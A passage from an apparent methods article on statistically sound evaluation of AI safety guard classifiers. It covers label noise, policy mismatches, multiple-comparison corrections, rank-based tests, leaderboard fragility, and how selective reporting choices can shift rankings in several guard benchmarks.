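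Label errors lower F1 more when harmful items are rare. If 17% of 1,000 responses are harmful and 5% of the labels flip at random, about 42 safe responses end up labeled harmful. A perfect classifier flags none of those 42, so its recall appears to be 80% and its F1 about 87. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* describes the same pattern in medicine, where unreliable expert readings make a test look less accurate than it is, by an amount that depends on kappa and on how common the condition is.

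Label errors can reverse the ranking of two classifiers when one of them tends to make the same errors. Random label errors make the classifiers harder to tell apart, but on average they do not reverse the ranking. Suppose a test set has 1,000 items, 50 of them mislabeled. Classifier A makes 100 real mistakes, 5 of them on mislabeled items, as chance would predict. Classifier B makes 120 real mistakes, but 30 of them match wrong labels. A scores 86% and B scores 89%, although B is the worse classifier. A larger test set with the same pattern of label errors would measure these scores more precisely but still rank B first.

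Such overlap can easily arise. A classifier may have learned from the same annotators who labeled the test set, or the classifier and the annotators may both react to alarming words in a harmless question. Research on image recognition suggests how large the problem can be. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) cites an audit of ten test sets in which label errors were enough to change model rankings, and a study of the ImageNet data set in which about half of the top models' remaining mistakes were not really mistakes.

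### When two benchmarks define harm differently

A label is mistaken if the benchmark's own instructions call for the opposite label. Many disputed labels are not mistaken. Annotators can follow their instructions perfectly and still contradict the labels in another benchmark with different instructions, which is a policy mismatch.

WildGuardTest's instructions define copyright violations and misinformation as harmful. Ovalle and colleagues' policy has 14 categories, none named for either, and when they filtered public benchmarks for agreement with that policy, they removed 100 of HarmBench's 239 prompts. Suppose one kind of request makes up 10% of each of two benchmarks, and is labeled harmful in one and safe in the other. A classifier that always gives the same request the same verdict can average at most 95% accuracy across the two.

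Two versions of NVIDIA's Aegis-Guard differ in how they treat borderline content, labeled "Needs Caution". The strict version treats it as harmful and the lenient one treats it as safe, so comparing their scores is close to a direct test of how much the definition of harm matters. In Rao and colleagues' results, the strict version led on WildGuardTest's prompts by 78.5 to 71.5, while the lenient one led on OpenAI's moderation set by 74.7 to 67.5. Both averaged 80.0 over the five public prompt sets. Neither version is better on every set, though some of the reversal may be due to the sets' different shares of harmful prompts.

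A label can conflict with one safety policy and still be correct under the benchmark's own instructions. *CourtGuard* (2026) introduces a guard that looks up a written policy before classifying, and lists benchmark labels that the paper considers wrong. In one example, the JailJudge benchmark gives the label "safe" to a response that recommends cinnamon and raw eggs for diabetes. *CourtGuard* argues that the response violates the safety policy of MLCommons, an industry consortium. That shows the label conflicts with MLCommons' policy, but the label is a mistake only if JailJudge's own instructions also class false medical advice as unsafe.

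Relabeling corrects mistakes, but it cannot remove a mismatch between policies unless everyone adopts the same one. A benchmark's makers can publish their policy and supply it to every model that accepts one. For two of its data sets, *PolyGuard* (2025) instead uses GPT-4o to label the prompts once under Llama Guard 3's policy and once under Aegis's, which gives two sets of correct answers.

### Labels made by machines

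Human labels are slow and expensive to collect. Rao and colleagues paid $2.50 per annotated pair, and larger benchmarks usually use machines for at least some of the labeling.

One substitute is a jury of language models that vote. Ovalle and colleagues compared the jury that labeled their training data with the majority of three human annotators, and found 88% agreement on 2,574 requests and 83% on 4,274 responses. Some of the disagreements must be human errors. But if they were all random errors by the jury, grading with such a jury would make differences between classifiers on responses look about a third smaller than they are. A separate panel of three language models labeled the responses in the company's own benchmark. The more serious worry is that language models may make the same mistakes as the classifiers they grade, most of which are themselves built from language models.

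Automatic toxicity scores are cheaper still, and much worse. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, compared 14 guards on 79,331 items. For 67,521 of these, including every safe one, the label came from Perspective, an automatic toxicity scorer. The researchers called an item unsafe if its highest score on seven kinds of toxicity exceeded 0.5. They also tried other cutoffs, and the share of unsafe items ran from 90.6% at a cutoff of 0.3 to 24.5% at 0.7. The F1 scores of the five guards with the highest recall changed as follows:

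| Guard | Cutoff 0.3 | Cutoff 0.5 | Cutoff 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 0.819 | 0.756 | 0.494 |
| Nemotron Safety | 0.756 | 0.761 | 0.525 |
| WildGuard | 0.739 | 0.734 | 0.531 |
| MD-Judge | 0.715 | 0.720 | 0.543 |
| Granite Guardian | 0.692 | 0.726 | 0.553 |

The order in the last column is the reverse of the order in the first, although only the labels changed. Harsh and colleagues call the rankings stable, which is true of the top guards' recall, the measure they rank by. But they also conclude that some guards are dangerously conservative, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught only 25% of the unsafe items. It caught just 9% of the profanity, which many safety policies permit. The same model caught 90% of the unsafe items in *CourtGuard*'s human-verified test suite, where its instructions matched the policy behind the labels. The two tests also used different items, but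 a low score against Perspective's labels is poor evidence that a guard misses dangerous content.

In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) built GuardZoo by relabeling 32,460 items from nine existing data sets under a single list of 15 harm categories, which deals with the mismatch between the sources. Three language models from different companies judged every item. If all three agreed on the verdict and the categories, their answer became the label. This settled 20,133 items, and trained annotators decided the remaining 12,327.

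The GuardZoo paper calls its benchmark "human-annotated", but people decided only 38% of the labels. It reports no agreement statistic for the annotators and no human check of the unanimous labels, so it has the same gap as WildGuardTest's recheck, on a larger scale. If the three models were wrong together on 5% of the items they agreed on, about 1,000 labels would be wrong, and a classifier that tends to make the same errors would be marked correct on those items. If people relabeled 300 randomly chosen unanimous items and found no errors, the rule of three would put the error rate among unanimous labels below about 1%.

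GuardZoo still seems the best of these substitutes, since people at least decide the contested cases under a written policy. Its results also suggest how much a guard's score depends on knowing that policy. The smallest Llama Guard 3 model, as released, had an F1 of 25.2 on GuardZoo, which rose to 89.9 after Mo and colleagues trained it on other GuardZoo items. Some of that gain may be real skill, but a good part probably comes from learning this benchmark's particular boundary between safe and unsafe content.

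### Correcting machine labels with a human sample

A benchmark's makers do not have to choose between a few human labels and many machine labels. Prediction-powered inference uses both, and as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, the small human-labeled set serves to correct the average bias of the machine labels. For a classifier's accuracy, the calculation is

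estimate = accuracy on all machine labels + (accuracy on human labels − accuracy on machine labels, both in the sample)

Say a language model has labeled 10,000 items, and the classifier agrees with it on 90.0%. People then label a random 400 of those items. In this sample, the classifier matches the machine label on 362 items (90.5%) and the human label on 338 (84.5%). The difference is −6.0 points. Adding it to 90.0% gives an estimate of 84.0% for the classifier's agreement with human labels across all 10,000 items.

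If the human and machine labels differ on 40 of the 400 items, the 95% interval is about ±3.1 points. The 400 human labels alone would give 84.5% ± 3.5. The machine labels alone would give 90.0% ± 0.6, which is about six points too high. The correction removes that bias whatever its cause, including errors that the machine shares with the classifier.

Adding machine labels improves precision only modestly here, by about as much as 120 extra human labels would, and the gain depends on a good machine judge. If the machine and human labels differed on 17% of the sample, as Ovalle and colleagues' jury and annotators did on responses, the interval would widen to about ±4.0, which is wider than with human labels alone. GPT-5.2 did even worse in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), matching people's preferences between chatbot answers only 68% of the time. *Prediction-Powered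 LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes PPI++, a refinement that gives machine labels less weight when the judge is poor.

In its basic form, the method needs humans to label a random sample of items. Labeling only the items on which models disagree would give the wrong correction, because those items are harder than the rest. The method also treats the human labels as correct, so the estimate reflects any mistakes in them and the policy the annotators followed.

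## What happens when many models are compared on many benchmarks?

At the 5% level, a test comparing two equally good models will wrongly find a difference one time in 20. Papers on safety classifiers usually make far more than one comparison. Ten models form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good and the 45 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be

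1 − 0.95^45 ≈ 0.90

The tests are not independent, because each model appears in nine of the pairs. With ten equally good models, a large test set and the same correlation between every two models' scores, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is about 63%. More benchmarks make the problem worse. Comparing one new guard with seven baselines on 14 benchmarks takes 98 tests, and about five of them would show a significant difference by chance even if all the guards were equally good.

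Comparing many models also inflates the top score. In the running example, an F1 of 0.80 had a standard error of 2.2 points. If ten equally good models had that standard error and unrelated errors, on average the top one would score about 3.4 points above its true value and 1.2 points above the runner-up.

### Three corrections

Suppose researchers compare a new guard with five baselines and get p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.042 and 0.300. Without correction, four of the five differences are significant.

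The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with five tests, each p-value must be at most 0.01 to count as significant. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false finding across all the tests, at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer significant differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on. It stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold, and that difference and all the remaining ones count as not significant.

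The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, which *Incoherent Values?* (2026) defines as the expected share of false positives among the findings. It compares the i-th smallest of the five p-values with a threshold of i × 0.05/5. The largest p-value at or below its threshold becomes the cutoff, and every difference with a p-value up to that cutoff counts as significant, even if it missed its own threshold. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence.

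| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 (pass) | 0.010 (pass) | 0.010 (pass) |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 (pass) | 0.020 (pass) |
| 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 (pass) |
| 0.042 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Findings | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, sees no advantage in Bonferroni over Holm except that it is easier to describe and draw. He also considers the false discovery rate less suitable for comparing algorithms, because researchers must decide what rate is acceptable. That seems a weak reason, since the usual 5% significance level is also a choice. A better reason is that a paper's main claim usually depends on one or two comparisons, and a method that tolerates a few false findings offers little protection against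 errors in those. Benjamini-Hochberg, which controls the false discovery rate, is more useful for screening dozens of models to decide which to test further.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes small test sets even less informative. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that a Bonferroni correction over 40 pairs of models multiplies the number of items needed by about 2.11. Detecting WildGuard's small lead over GPT-4 on XSTest-Resp would then take roughly 1,500 to 6,100 responses instead of 700 to 2,900.

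A difference that remains statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons can still be small. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measured how the software around a language model affects its safety. One setup differed significantly from direct use of the model after Holm's correction (p = 0.017), but an equivalence test showed that the difference was smaller than two percentage points.

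### Which tests to correct for

A family is the set of tests that a correction covers, and its size can change whether a result is significant. With ten models, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0056 for comparing a new guard only with its nine baselines and 0.0011 for comparing every pair. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) applied the 0.0011 threshold to ten guards. Demšar recommends the smaller family when the only question is whether a new method beats the existing ones.

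Researchers should choose which family of tests to correct for before they see the p-values, as *Resolution Diagnostics* does. Otherwise, they can pick whichever family keeps a favorite result significant. The family should also include tests they ran but did not report. *evalci* (2026) ranks nine language models and highlights the eight gaps between adjacent models, but it corrects for all 36 pairs because it tested them all.

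A single comparison named in advance needs no correction for multiple comparisons. For example, researchers might commit to testing whether their guard has higher recall than Llama Guard 4 on one benchmark at a 5% false positive rate. They can still report other comparisons, as long as they label them exploratory.

The claim that a guard beats every baseline doesn't need a correction either. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) gives a general test of whether a model wins at least a chosen number of comparisons. To show that it wins all of them, the test only requires the largest p-value to be at most 0.05. This is already strict, because the claim fails if any one comparison does. In the example above, the p-value of 0.300 rules the claim out. Naming the specific baselines that the guard beats does require a correction.

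### How many wins would luck produce?

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* claims top performance on 8 of 14 English benchmarks. Six of the 13 rows in each table are versions of Qwen3Guard. If all 13 rows were equally good and their errors unrelated, one of those six would lead a given benchmark with probability 6/13. Qwen3Guard would then lead about 6.5 of the 14 benchmarks on average by chance, and eight or more about 29% of the time.

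That reference value is probably too high, because the six rows are versions of one model and tend to succeed and fail together. The largest version alone, in the strict mode that treats controversial content as unsafe, gives a cleaner count. Against seven baselines, it would win an average of 1.75 out of 14 by chance, and it has seven outright wins and one tie. Picking that row after seeing the results favors Qwen somewhat, and some datasets appear in both the prompt and response tables. Even so, the evidence for this model is stronger than "8 out of 14" suggests.

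Some researchers count only statistically significant wins. Demšar objects that this throws away evidence. If one method narrowly won on each of 1,000 independent data sets, luck would be a very poor explanation, even if no single win was significant. The count can also include wins that arose by chance. Dror and colleagues calculate that if two equally good methods were compared on 100 independent data sets, there would be at least one significant win 99.4% of the time.

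Dror and colleagues recommend correcting p-values to avoid overcounting wins. If researchers count only the wins that remain significant after Holm's procedure, the count will exceed the true number of wins at most 5% of the time. In one example from Dror and colleagues, a method for judging whether product reviews are positive significantly outperformed an older one in 10 of 12 setups before correction and in 6 after it.

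### Treating benchmarks as the sample

Demšar recommends another approach, which treats each benchmark as a single observation. The usual test for two models is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The researcher takes the difference between the models on each benchmark, ranks the differences by absolute size, and adds up the ranks of each model's wins. If the models were equally good, each difference would be as likely to favor one model as the other.

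The English prompt table in the Qwen report includes two earlier guards, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B and WildGuard, with these F1 scores:

| Benchmark | PolyGuard | WildGuard | Difference | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.5 | 70.8 | +0.7 | 3 |
| OpenAI moderation | 74.1 | 72.1 | +2.0 | 6 |
| Aegis | 90.3 | 89.4 | +0.9 | 5 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.3 | 80.7 | +5.6 | 7 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100.0 | 99.5 | +0.5 | 2 |
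| HarmBench | 98.7 | 98.9 | −0.2 | 1 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.1 | 88.9 | −0.8 | 4 |
| Average | 87.0 | 85.8 | +1.2 | |

PolyGuard has the higher average and wins on five of the seven benchmarks, though it wins SimpleSafetyTests by only a single prompt. When the seven differences are ranked from smallest to largest, the ranks of WildGuard's two wins add up to 5. If neither model were better, all 2^7 = 128 combinations of signs would be equally likely, and WildGuard's ranks would add up to 5 or less in 10 of them. Counting equally lopsided results in WildGuard's favor doubles this to 20, which gives p = 20/128, or about 0.16, so luck could easily explain PolyGuard's lead.

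With only seven benchmarks, this test can hardly produce a different result. Even if one model won on all seven, the p-value would be 2/128, or 0.016. A Bonferroni correction for four baselines lowers the significance threshold to 0.0125, so no result on seven benchmarks can be significant after correcting for four or more baselines. Holm's procedure has the same problem because its first threshold is the same. PolyGuard beats Llama Guard 4 on all seven benchmarks, by 11.1 points on average, but even that difference would not be significant after either correction. Researchers would need at least nine benchmarks for a significant result to be possible against seven baselines, and at least eleven for all 45 pairs of ten models.

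PolyGuard's lead over Llama Guard 4 may still be real. The Wilcoxon test gives the 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests as much weight as the much larger WildGuardTest, and it ignores how precisely each benchmark measures a score. A test that resamples individual items can detect much smaller differences. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) used such a test, resampling related items together, to evaluate a guard for images and text on nine public benchmarks. The guard led the strongest baseline of its type by 1.49 points, with a Holm-corrected p-value of 0.0008, whereas a Wilcoxon test on nine benchmarks cannot give a p-value below about 0.004.

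Resampling items estimates whether a lead would hold on new items from the same benchmarks, whereas the Wilcoxon test estimates whether it would hold on new benchmarks. The benchmarks in the Wilcoxon test should therefore be a random sample of those that matter. The seven prompt sets are the ones customarily used, and two of them are versions of Aegis, so they probably provide less independent evidence than the test assumes.

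The choice of benchmarks can change which model ranks first. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) ranked about 55 models on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks from SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight language tasks. Six different models ranked first on at least one set.

### Ranking more than two models

For more than two models, Demšar recommends the Friedman test, which ranks the models on each benchmark and averages each model's ranks. With N benchmarks, k models and average ranks R, the statistic is

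χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × [sum of R² − k(k + 1)²/4]

The seven baselines in the Qwen prompt table have these average ranks, where 1 is best:

| Model | Average rank | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 2.43 | 87.0 |
| NemoGuard | 2.71 | 82.9 |
| WildGuard | 3.07 | 85.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.64 | 79.4 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 5.14 | 70.4 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 5.14 | 70.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 5.86 | 75.9 |

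NemoGuard ranks above WildGuard despite a lower average F1, because one poor result pulls its average down. It scores 75.2 on HarmBench, where WildGuard scores 98.9. The Friedman statistic is 16.8 (p ≈ 0.01), so the baselines are probably not all equally good.

The Nemenyi test then identifies which pairs of models differ. With seven models and seven benchmarks, it counts two models as different only if their average ranks are at least 3.41 apart. Only PolyGuard and Llama Guard 4 meet this threshold, with ranks 3.43 apart, so the test finds one difference among 21 pairs. *MARS* (2026) warns that the Nemenyi test often misses real differences when there are few data sets.

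Its result for a pair of models can also depend on which other models are compared, as *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) showed with seven classifiers on 54 data sets. *The Heterogeneous Ensembles of Standard Classification Algorithms (HESCA)* (2017) instead ran Wilcoxon tests on all pairs with Holm's correction. That avoids this dependence, but with seven benchmarks, no difference among these guards could reach statistical significance.

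### How fragile are leaderboard rankings?

A model can have a higher average score than another without beating it on most benchmarks, and removing a single benchmark can erase its lead. *Position* (Oh, 2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, checks how often these problems occur on ten public leaderboards for language models, speech recognition, image understanding, video generation, tabular data and forecasting. None of the leaderboards ranks safety classifiers.

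Oh took the top 20 models on each leaderboard, or all 14 where there were fewer, and compared every pair. For the model with the better average in each pair, he calculated three diagnostics:

- The effect size (Cohen's d) is the average lead divided by the standard deviation of the lead across tasks. It fails at 0.2 or below.
- The win rate is the share of tasks on which the model with the better average wins. It fails at 60% or below.
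- The breakdown point is the smallest share of tasks whose removal would erase or reverse the lead. It fails at 20% or below.

A comparison is fragile if it fails at least one of them. The table gives the percentage of pairs that failed.

| Leaderboard | Tasks | Effect size | Win rate | Breakdown point | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | 57 | 23 | 34 | 35 | 39 |
| LiveBench | 21 | 22 | 39 | 36 | 44 |
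| Open ASR | 8 | 30 | 35 | 32 | 46 |
| Open VLM | 29 | 26 | 21 | 41 | 42 |
| VBench | 16 | 22 | 34 | 47 | 54 |
| TabArena, two classes | 30 | 28 | 38 | 59 | 61 |
| TabArena, several classes | 8 | 44 | 42 | 52 | 59 |
| TabArena, regression | 13 | 3 | 47 | 55 | 58 |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error | 72 | 29 | 46 | 57 | 62 |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | 72 | 55 | 60 | 75 | 75 |

About 52% of all 1,702 pairs were fragile. The last two rows use the same models and forecasting tasks, so the 13-point difference between them comes entirely from the scoring rule. Squaring the errors lets a few very bad forecasts dominate the average.

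Fragility was highest near the top of the ranking. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, 53% of pairs among the top 10 models were fragile, compared with 20% among the top 60. Using more subjects didn't reduce fragility. Among the top 20 models, 30% of pairs were fragile with 7 of the 57 subjects and 39% with all 57.

PolyGuard's lead over WildGuard passes all three diagnostics, with an effect size of 0.59, a win rate of 71%, and a breakdown point of 57%. The breakdown point means that, based on the published scores, reversing the lead would require removing four of the seven benchmarks. Removing Aegis 2.0 alone would shrink the lead from 1.2 points to 0.5.

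Yet the Wilcoxon p-value for the same comparison was 0.16. Passing the diagnostics is weak evidence of a real difference when there are so few benchmarks. Two equally good models would split seven benchmarks five to two or more unevenly about 45% of the time. In Oh's results for the speech recognition leaderboard, which has eight data sets, 54% of pairs passed all three diagnostics, but only 9% had a Wilcoxon p-value below 0.05.

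Oh defends the thresholds against the objection that they are too strict, especially since failing any one of them is enough. He argues that each is lenient by itself. Other researchers recommend a win rate of 75% before claiming that one algorithm is better, an effect size of 0.2 is conventionally "small", and 20% is a standard cutoff for a fragile estimate. He adds that the diagnostics catch different weaknesses, and that fragility stays high when he relaxes a threshold.

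The last part of the reply is weaker than it sounds. Oh states in the main text that fragility exceeds 50% on all ten leaderboards even under the most lenient individual threshold, but four were already below 50% at the default settings. When he lowered the required win rate to 50%, fragility ranged from 35% to 75%, with five leaderboards below 50%. He relaxed only one threshold at a time, so the other two still applied.

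A high fragility rate may also reflect how close the models are, since comparisons between nearly equal models should look fragile. But this doesn't undermine Oh's main recommendation, which is to write that a model "ranks first on this benchmark" when that is all the researchers have shown, and to also report its win rate and effect size. He accepts that an average can be good enough for choosing a model.

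## Can choices made after seeing the results change which model wins?

The tests in the last section take the scores in the table as given. To produce those scores, researchers have to decide how to run each model, how to count an ambiguous answer, which items to keep and which average to print. Usually several options are defensible, and this analytic flexibility becomes a problem when researchers can see which option favors the model they prefer. The finished table doesn't show whether they chose before or after seeing the results, but readers can sometimes work out how much the choice mattered. Three papers on safety classifiers include enough numbers to do that.

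### Qwen3Guard's two modes

Qwen3Guard labels content as safe, unsafe or controversial, where controversial means that its harmfulness depends on the context or on the policy in force. Benchmarks have only two labels, so strict mode counts controversial items as unsafe and loose mode counts them as safe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* lists scores for both modes on every benchmark, but its averages use the higher of the two scores on each one.

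These are the F1 scores of the largest version, with 8 billion parameters, on English prompts:

| Benchmark | Strict | Loose | Better mode | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
| OpenAI moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 74.1 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 91.4 | 90.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.1 | 86.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
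| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.9 | 88.1 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 | 90.0 | 87.0 |

Qwen3Guard leads PolyGuard by 3.0 points if its better mode is chosen separately for each benchmark, but trails by about 0.7 if either mode is used for all of them. Using one mode throughout lowers the smallest version's score from 88.1 to 84.7 or 84.6, depending on the mode, which is also below WildGuard's 85.8.

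The Qwen Team disclosed in the caption of each results table that the average uses the best mode for each benchmark, and the selected scores are underlined. The caption of the summary chart on the first page has no such note.

The team also justifies its choice of mode by noting that benchmarks follow different policies. Aegis is stricter than OpenAI's moderation set, so controversial items should be classified differently on each. A company that deploys a guard knows its own policy and would pick the mode that fits. The two modes differ by 12 to 15 points on ToxicChat, Aegis and OpenAI's set, which is too large a gap for the choice to be due to chance.

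This is a good argument for having a third label, but it supports the average less well, because the baselines had no such choice. The team's example of a policy mismatch is WildGuard, which fits Aegis well but is too restrictive on OpenAI's set. Loose mode solves that problem for Qwen3Guard, and a higher threshold might have solved it for WildGuard. Lenin and colleagues estimate that using a separate threshold for each benchmark adds about three points, which is close to the 3.7 points Qwen3Guard gains here.

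The report also includes an experiment that separates the effect of the controversial label from the effect of choosing a mode. A 4-billion-parameter version trained without the label averages 85.8 across its seven prompt scores. The matching version with the label averages 85.6 in strict mode, 85.1 in loose mode and 89.4 when the better mode is chosen for each score. On prompts, the label therefore helps only users who can tell which mode suits their data, not those who have to use one mode everywhere.

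On English responses, the choice of mode hardly matters. The largest version averages 83.6 in strict mode, 82.4 in loose mode and 83.9 with the better of the two, all above the best baseline, WildGuard, at 79.9. Even the smallest version beats WildGuard in either fixed mode, averaging 81.6 in one and 81.1 in the other.

The smallest version's lead does depend on a different choice, the inclusion of Think, one of the seven response sets. The Qwen Team built Think from the reasoning that models write before they answer, and WildGuard scores only 71.4 on it. Without Think, WildGuard averages 81.4 and the smallest Qwen3Guard 81.3 in its better fixed mode, while the largest still leads with 83.6 or 82.3, depending on the mode. Including Think is reasonable, since guards may well have to check such reasoning, but the Qwen Team also developed the winning model.

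Separate measurements show the same pattern for prompts. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which introduces a guard from Alibaba, lists Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes separately in a table of ten prompt benchmarks. The largest Qwen3Guard averages 77.7 in strict mode and 78.1 in loose mode, both below PolyGuard's 79.4. Taking the better mode on each benchmark would raise Qwen3Guard's average to 81.9, again putting it ahead.

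Other researchers have handled the controversial label differently. *PGuard* (2026) runs Qwen3Guard only in strict mode. Ovalle and colleagues report both modes in their tables but average them in their main figures. On that average, Qwen3Guard catches 65.6% of harmful responses at a 5% false positive rate, just behind Shieldstral, a small guard from Mistral AI, at 65.7%. In strict mode alone, Qwen3Guard catches 66.3% and would have been the runner-up.

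### First place or tenth

In Harsh and colleagues' comparison of 14 guards, which guard ranks first by recall depends on how the same label is counted. They counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as harmful, and the 4-billion-parameter version came first with 84.0% recall. Counting the label as safe would have lowered its recall to 46.8% and put it in tenth place.

Recall doesn't count false alarms, so a program that flagged everything would beat all 14 guards on recall. Harsh and colleagues' confusion matrix, which breaks down a model's right and wrong verdicts by type, shows how often Qwen Guard raises false alarms in the setting that ranks first. Safe prompts make up 45.3% of the benchmark, and safe prompts that Qwen Guard wrongly flags make up 20.9%, so it flags about 46% of safe prompts (20.9 / 45.3).

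For the other rows below, the false positive rates follow from the published recall and precision.

| Guard | Recall | Safe prompts flagged | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard, controversial as harmful | 84.0% | 46% | 75.6 | 70.4% |
| Nemotron Safety | 77.3% | 31% | 76.1 | 73.4% |
| PoliteGuard | 58.7% | 54% | 57.8 | 53.1% |
| Qwen Guard, controversial as safe | 46.8% | 7% | 61.3 | 67.8% |
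| ShieldGemma | 45.5% | 12% | 58.6 | 64.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 24.9% | 7% | 38.0 | 55.6% |

NVIDIA's Nemotron leads all 14 guards on F1 and accuracy. When controversial items are counted as harmful, Qwen Guard ranks first by recall, second by F1 and fifth by accuracy. When they are counted as safe, it ranks tenth by recall, eighth by F1 and seventh by accuracy.

Harsh and colleagues disclose the choice in a table and list it among their main findings, including the drop to tenth place, although the abstract reports the 84.0% without mentioning the choice. They argue that a deployed system must either block or allow each message, so operators can't act on a third label. They also argue that missing harmful content is worse than a false alarm, and point out that F1 rises by 14.3 points when controversial items count as harmful.

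If missed harm matters that much, however, the other guards should also have been tested at settings that flag more. Harsh and colleagues ran the models in their default configurations, so the ranking partly measures how cautious each developer's default is. PoliteGuard, a politeness detector from Intel, catches 59% of harmful prompts but also flags 54% of safe ones, which is barely better than flagging at random. Ranked by recall, it would still place above Qwen Guard in Qwen Guard's more selective setting.

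The table contains good evidence for Qwen Guard, though the headline cites different evidence. With controversial items counted as safe, Qwen Guard has about the same false positive rate as gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and catches nearly twice as much. It also catches slightly more than ShieldGemma with fewer false alarms. The safe labels come from automatic toxicity scores, which limits what we can conclude from any of these numbers, but on those labels Qwen Guard is clearly better than both models. Its lead over Nemotron in recall comes with 15 more false alarms for every 100 safe prompts, and whether that is an improvement depends on how much a false alarm matters.

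### Three views of the same benchmarks

Ovalle and colleagues tested their guard, Iris Content Guard, on four public sets of requests and six of responses. They report averages for three versions of each group: the original sets, the policy-filtered sets, and the filtered sets rebalanced to be half harmful. The table gives the mean F1 of four of the seven models, including every model with the highest score in a column.

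| Model | Requests, original | Requests, filtered | Requests, balanced | Responses, original | Responses, filtered | Responses, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 81.6 | 94.1 | **94.9** | 82.0 | 93.3 | **95.3** |
| Shieldstral | **81.9** | 87.4 | 90.6 | **85.3** | 90.4 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 77.0 | 94.0 | 93.2 | 77.8 | **93.9** | 94.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 77.9 | **94.2** | 93.5 | 78.1 | 93.1 | 94.3 |

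Each view has a different winner, and on the original sets it is Shieldstral.

All three views are defensible. The original sets allow comparison with other papers, but when a benchmark's policy differs from the one in a model's instructions, they penalize the model for following its instructions. Filtering removes that penalty. Balancing keeps one class from dominating, although a 50% share of harmful items is no more realistic than any other.

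The filtering relied on two of the compared models, DeepSeek and GLM, which are also the top two on the filtered sets. Both classified every item under Iris's policy, and the researchers removed an item if both disagreed with its label. This removed 16.0% of requests and 16.2% of responses, mostly items that the benchmarks label harmful. If DeepSeek and GLM gave the same verdicts in the test, the filtering removed every mistake they shared but kept the mistakes that only Iris made.

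The bias is probably small. Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose model that took no part in the filtering, gained 16.8 points on requests, about as much as DeepSeek (17.0) and GLM (16.3), so most of the gain seems to come from removing real policy conflicts. Any remaining bias works against Iris in the comparison with DeepSeek and GLM, so the researchers cannot have benefited from it there. Shieldstral gained only 5.5 points, perhaps because it tends to agree with the benchmarks' labels even when they conflict with the policy in its prompt.

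Ovalle and colleagues report all three views, and say they include the full sets because the filtered results depend on the two models' decisions. Their abstract mentions only the filtered view, and its claim that Iris "matches much larger reasoning models" is a fair description of those results. A reader who cares about the benchmarks' own definitions of harm would prefer Shieldstral, but would have to look at the chart or the appendix to find that out.

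According to the abstract, Iris has a higher F1 than all seven rivals on the company's own benchmark. For requests, this claim depends on a 0.3-point lead over DeepSeek, which is reported without a confidence interval. The approximate formula for F1 gives Iris's score of 88.8 a range of about 87.6 to 90.0. The published scores and false alarms also imply that the two models are effectively tied on accuracy, with about 338 errors for Iris and 336 for DeepSeek on the 3,195 requests.

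Iris's lead is much larger at a 5% false positive rate, where it detects 78.6% of harmful requests and the next best model, Qwen3.8-27B, detects 66.1%. The researchers had set each model's threshold on the same items they then scored, which can inflate a model's result because the threshold is fitted to chance features of those items. To check for this, they repeated the comparison with cross-validation, which splits the items into five parts and scores each part using a threshold set on the other four. They kept each conversation within one part and used 20 random splits. No model's result moved by more than 1.2 points, and Iris came first in every split.

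The choice of reasoning effort mattered more. The main figures show the reasoning models at their highest effort setting, which is not always their best. Qwen3.8-27B catches more at low effort, 70.6% of harmful requests instead of 66.1% and 57.2% of harmful responses instead of 39.5%. DeepSeek also does better at medium effort than at the highest, while GLM does worse at low effort. The appendix reports all of these results. With Qwen3.8-27B at low effort, Iris's lead on requests shrinks from 12.5 points to 8.0, so Iris still leads, but the margin in the abstract is too large.

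### Who gets the tuning?

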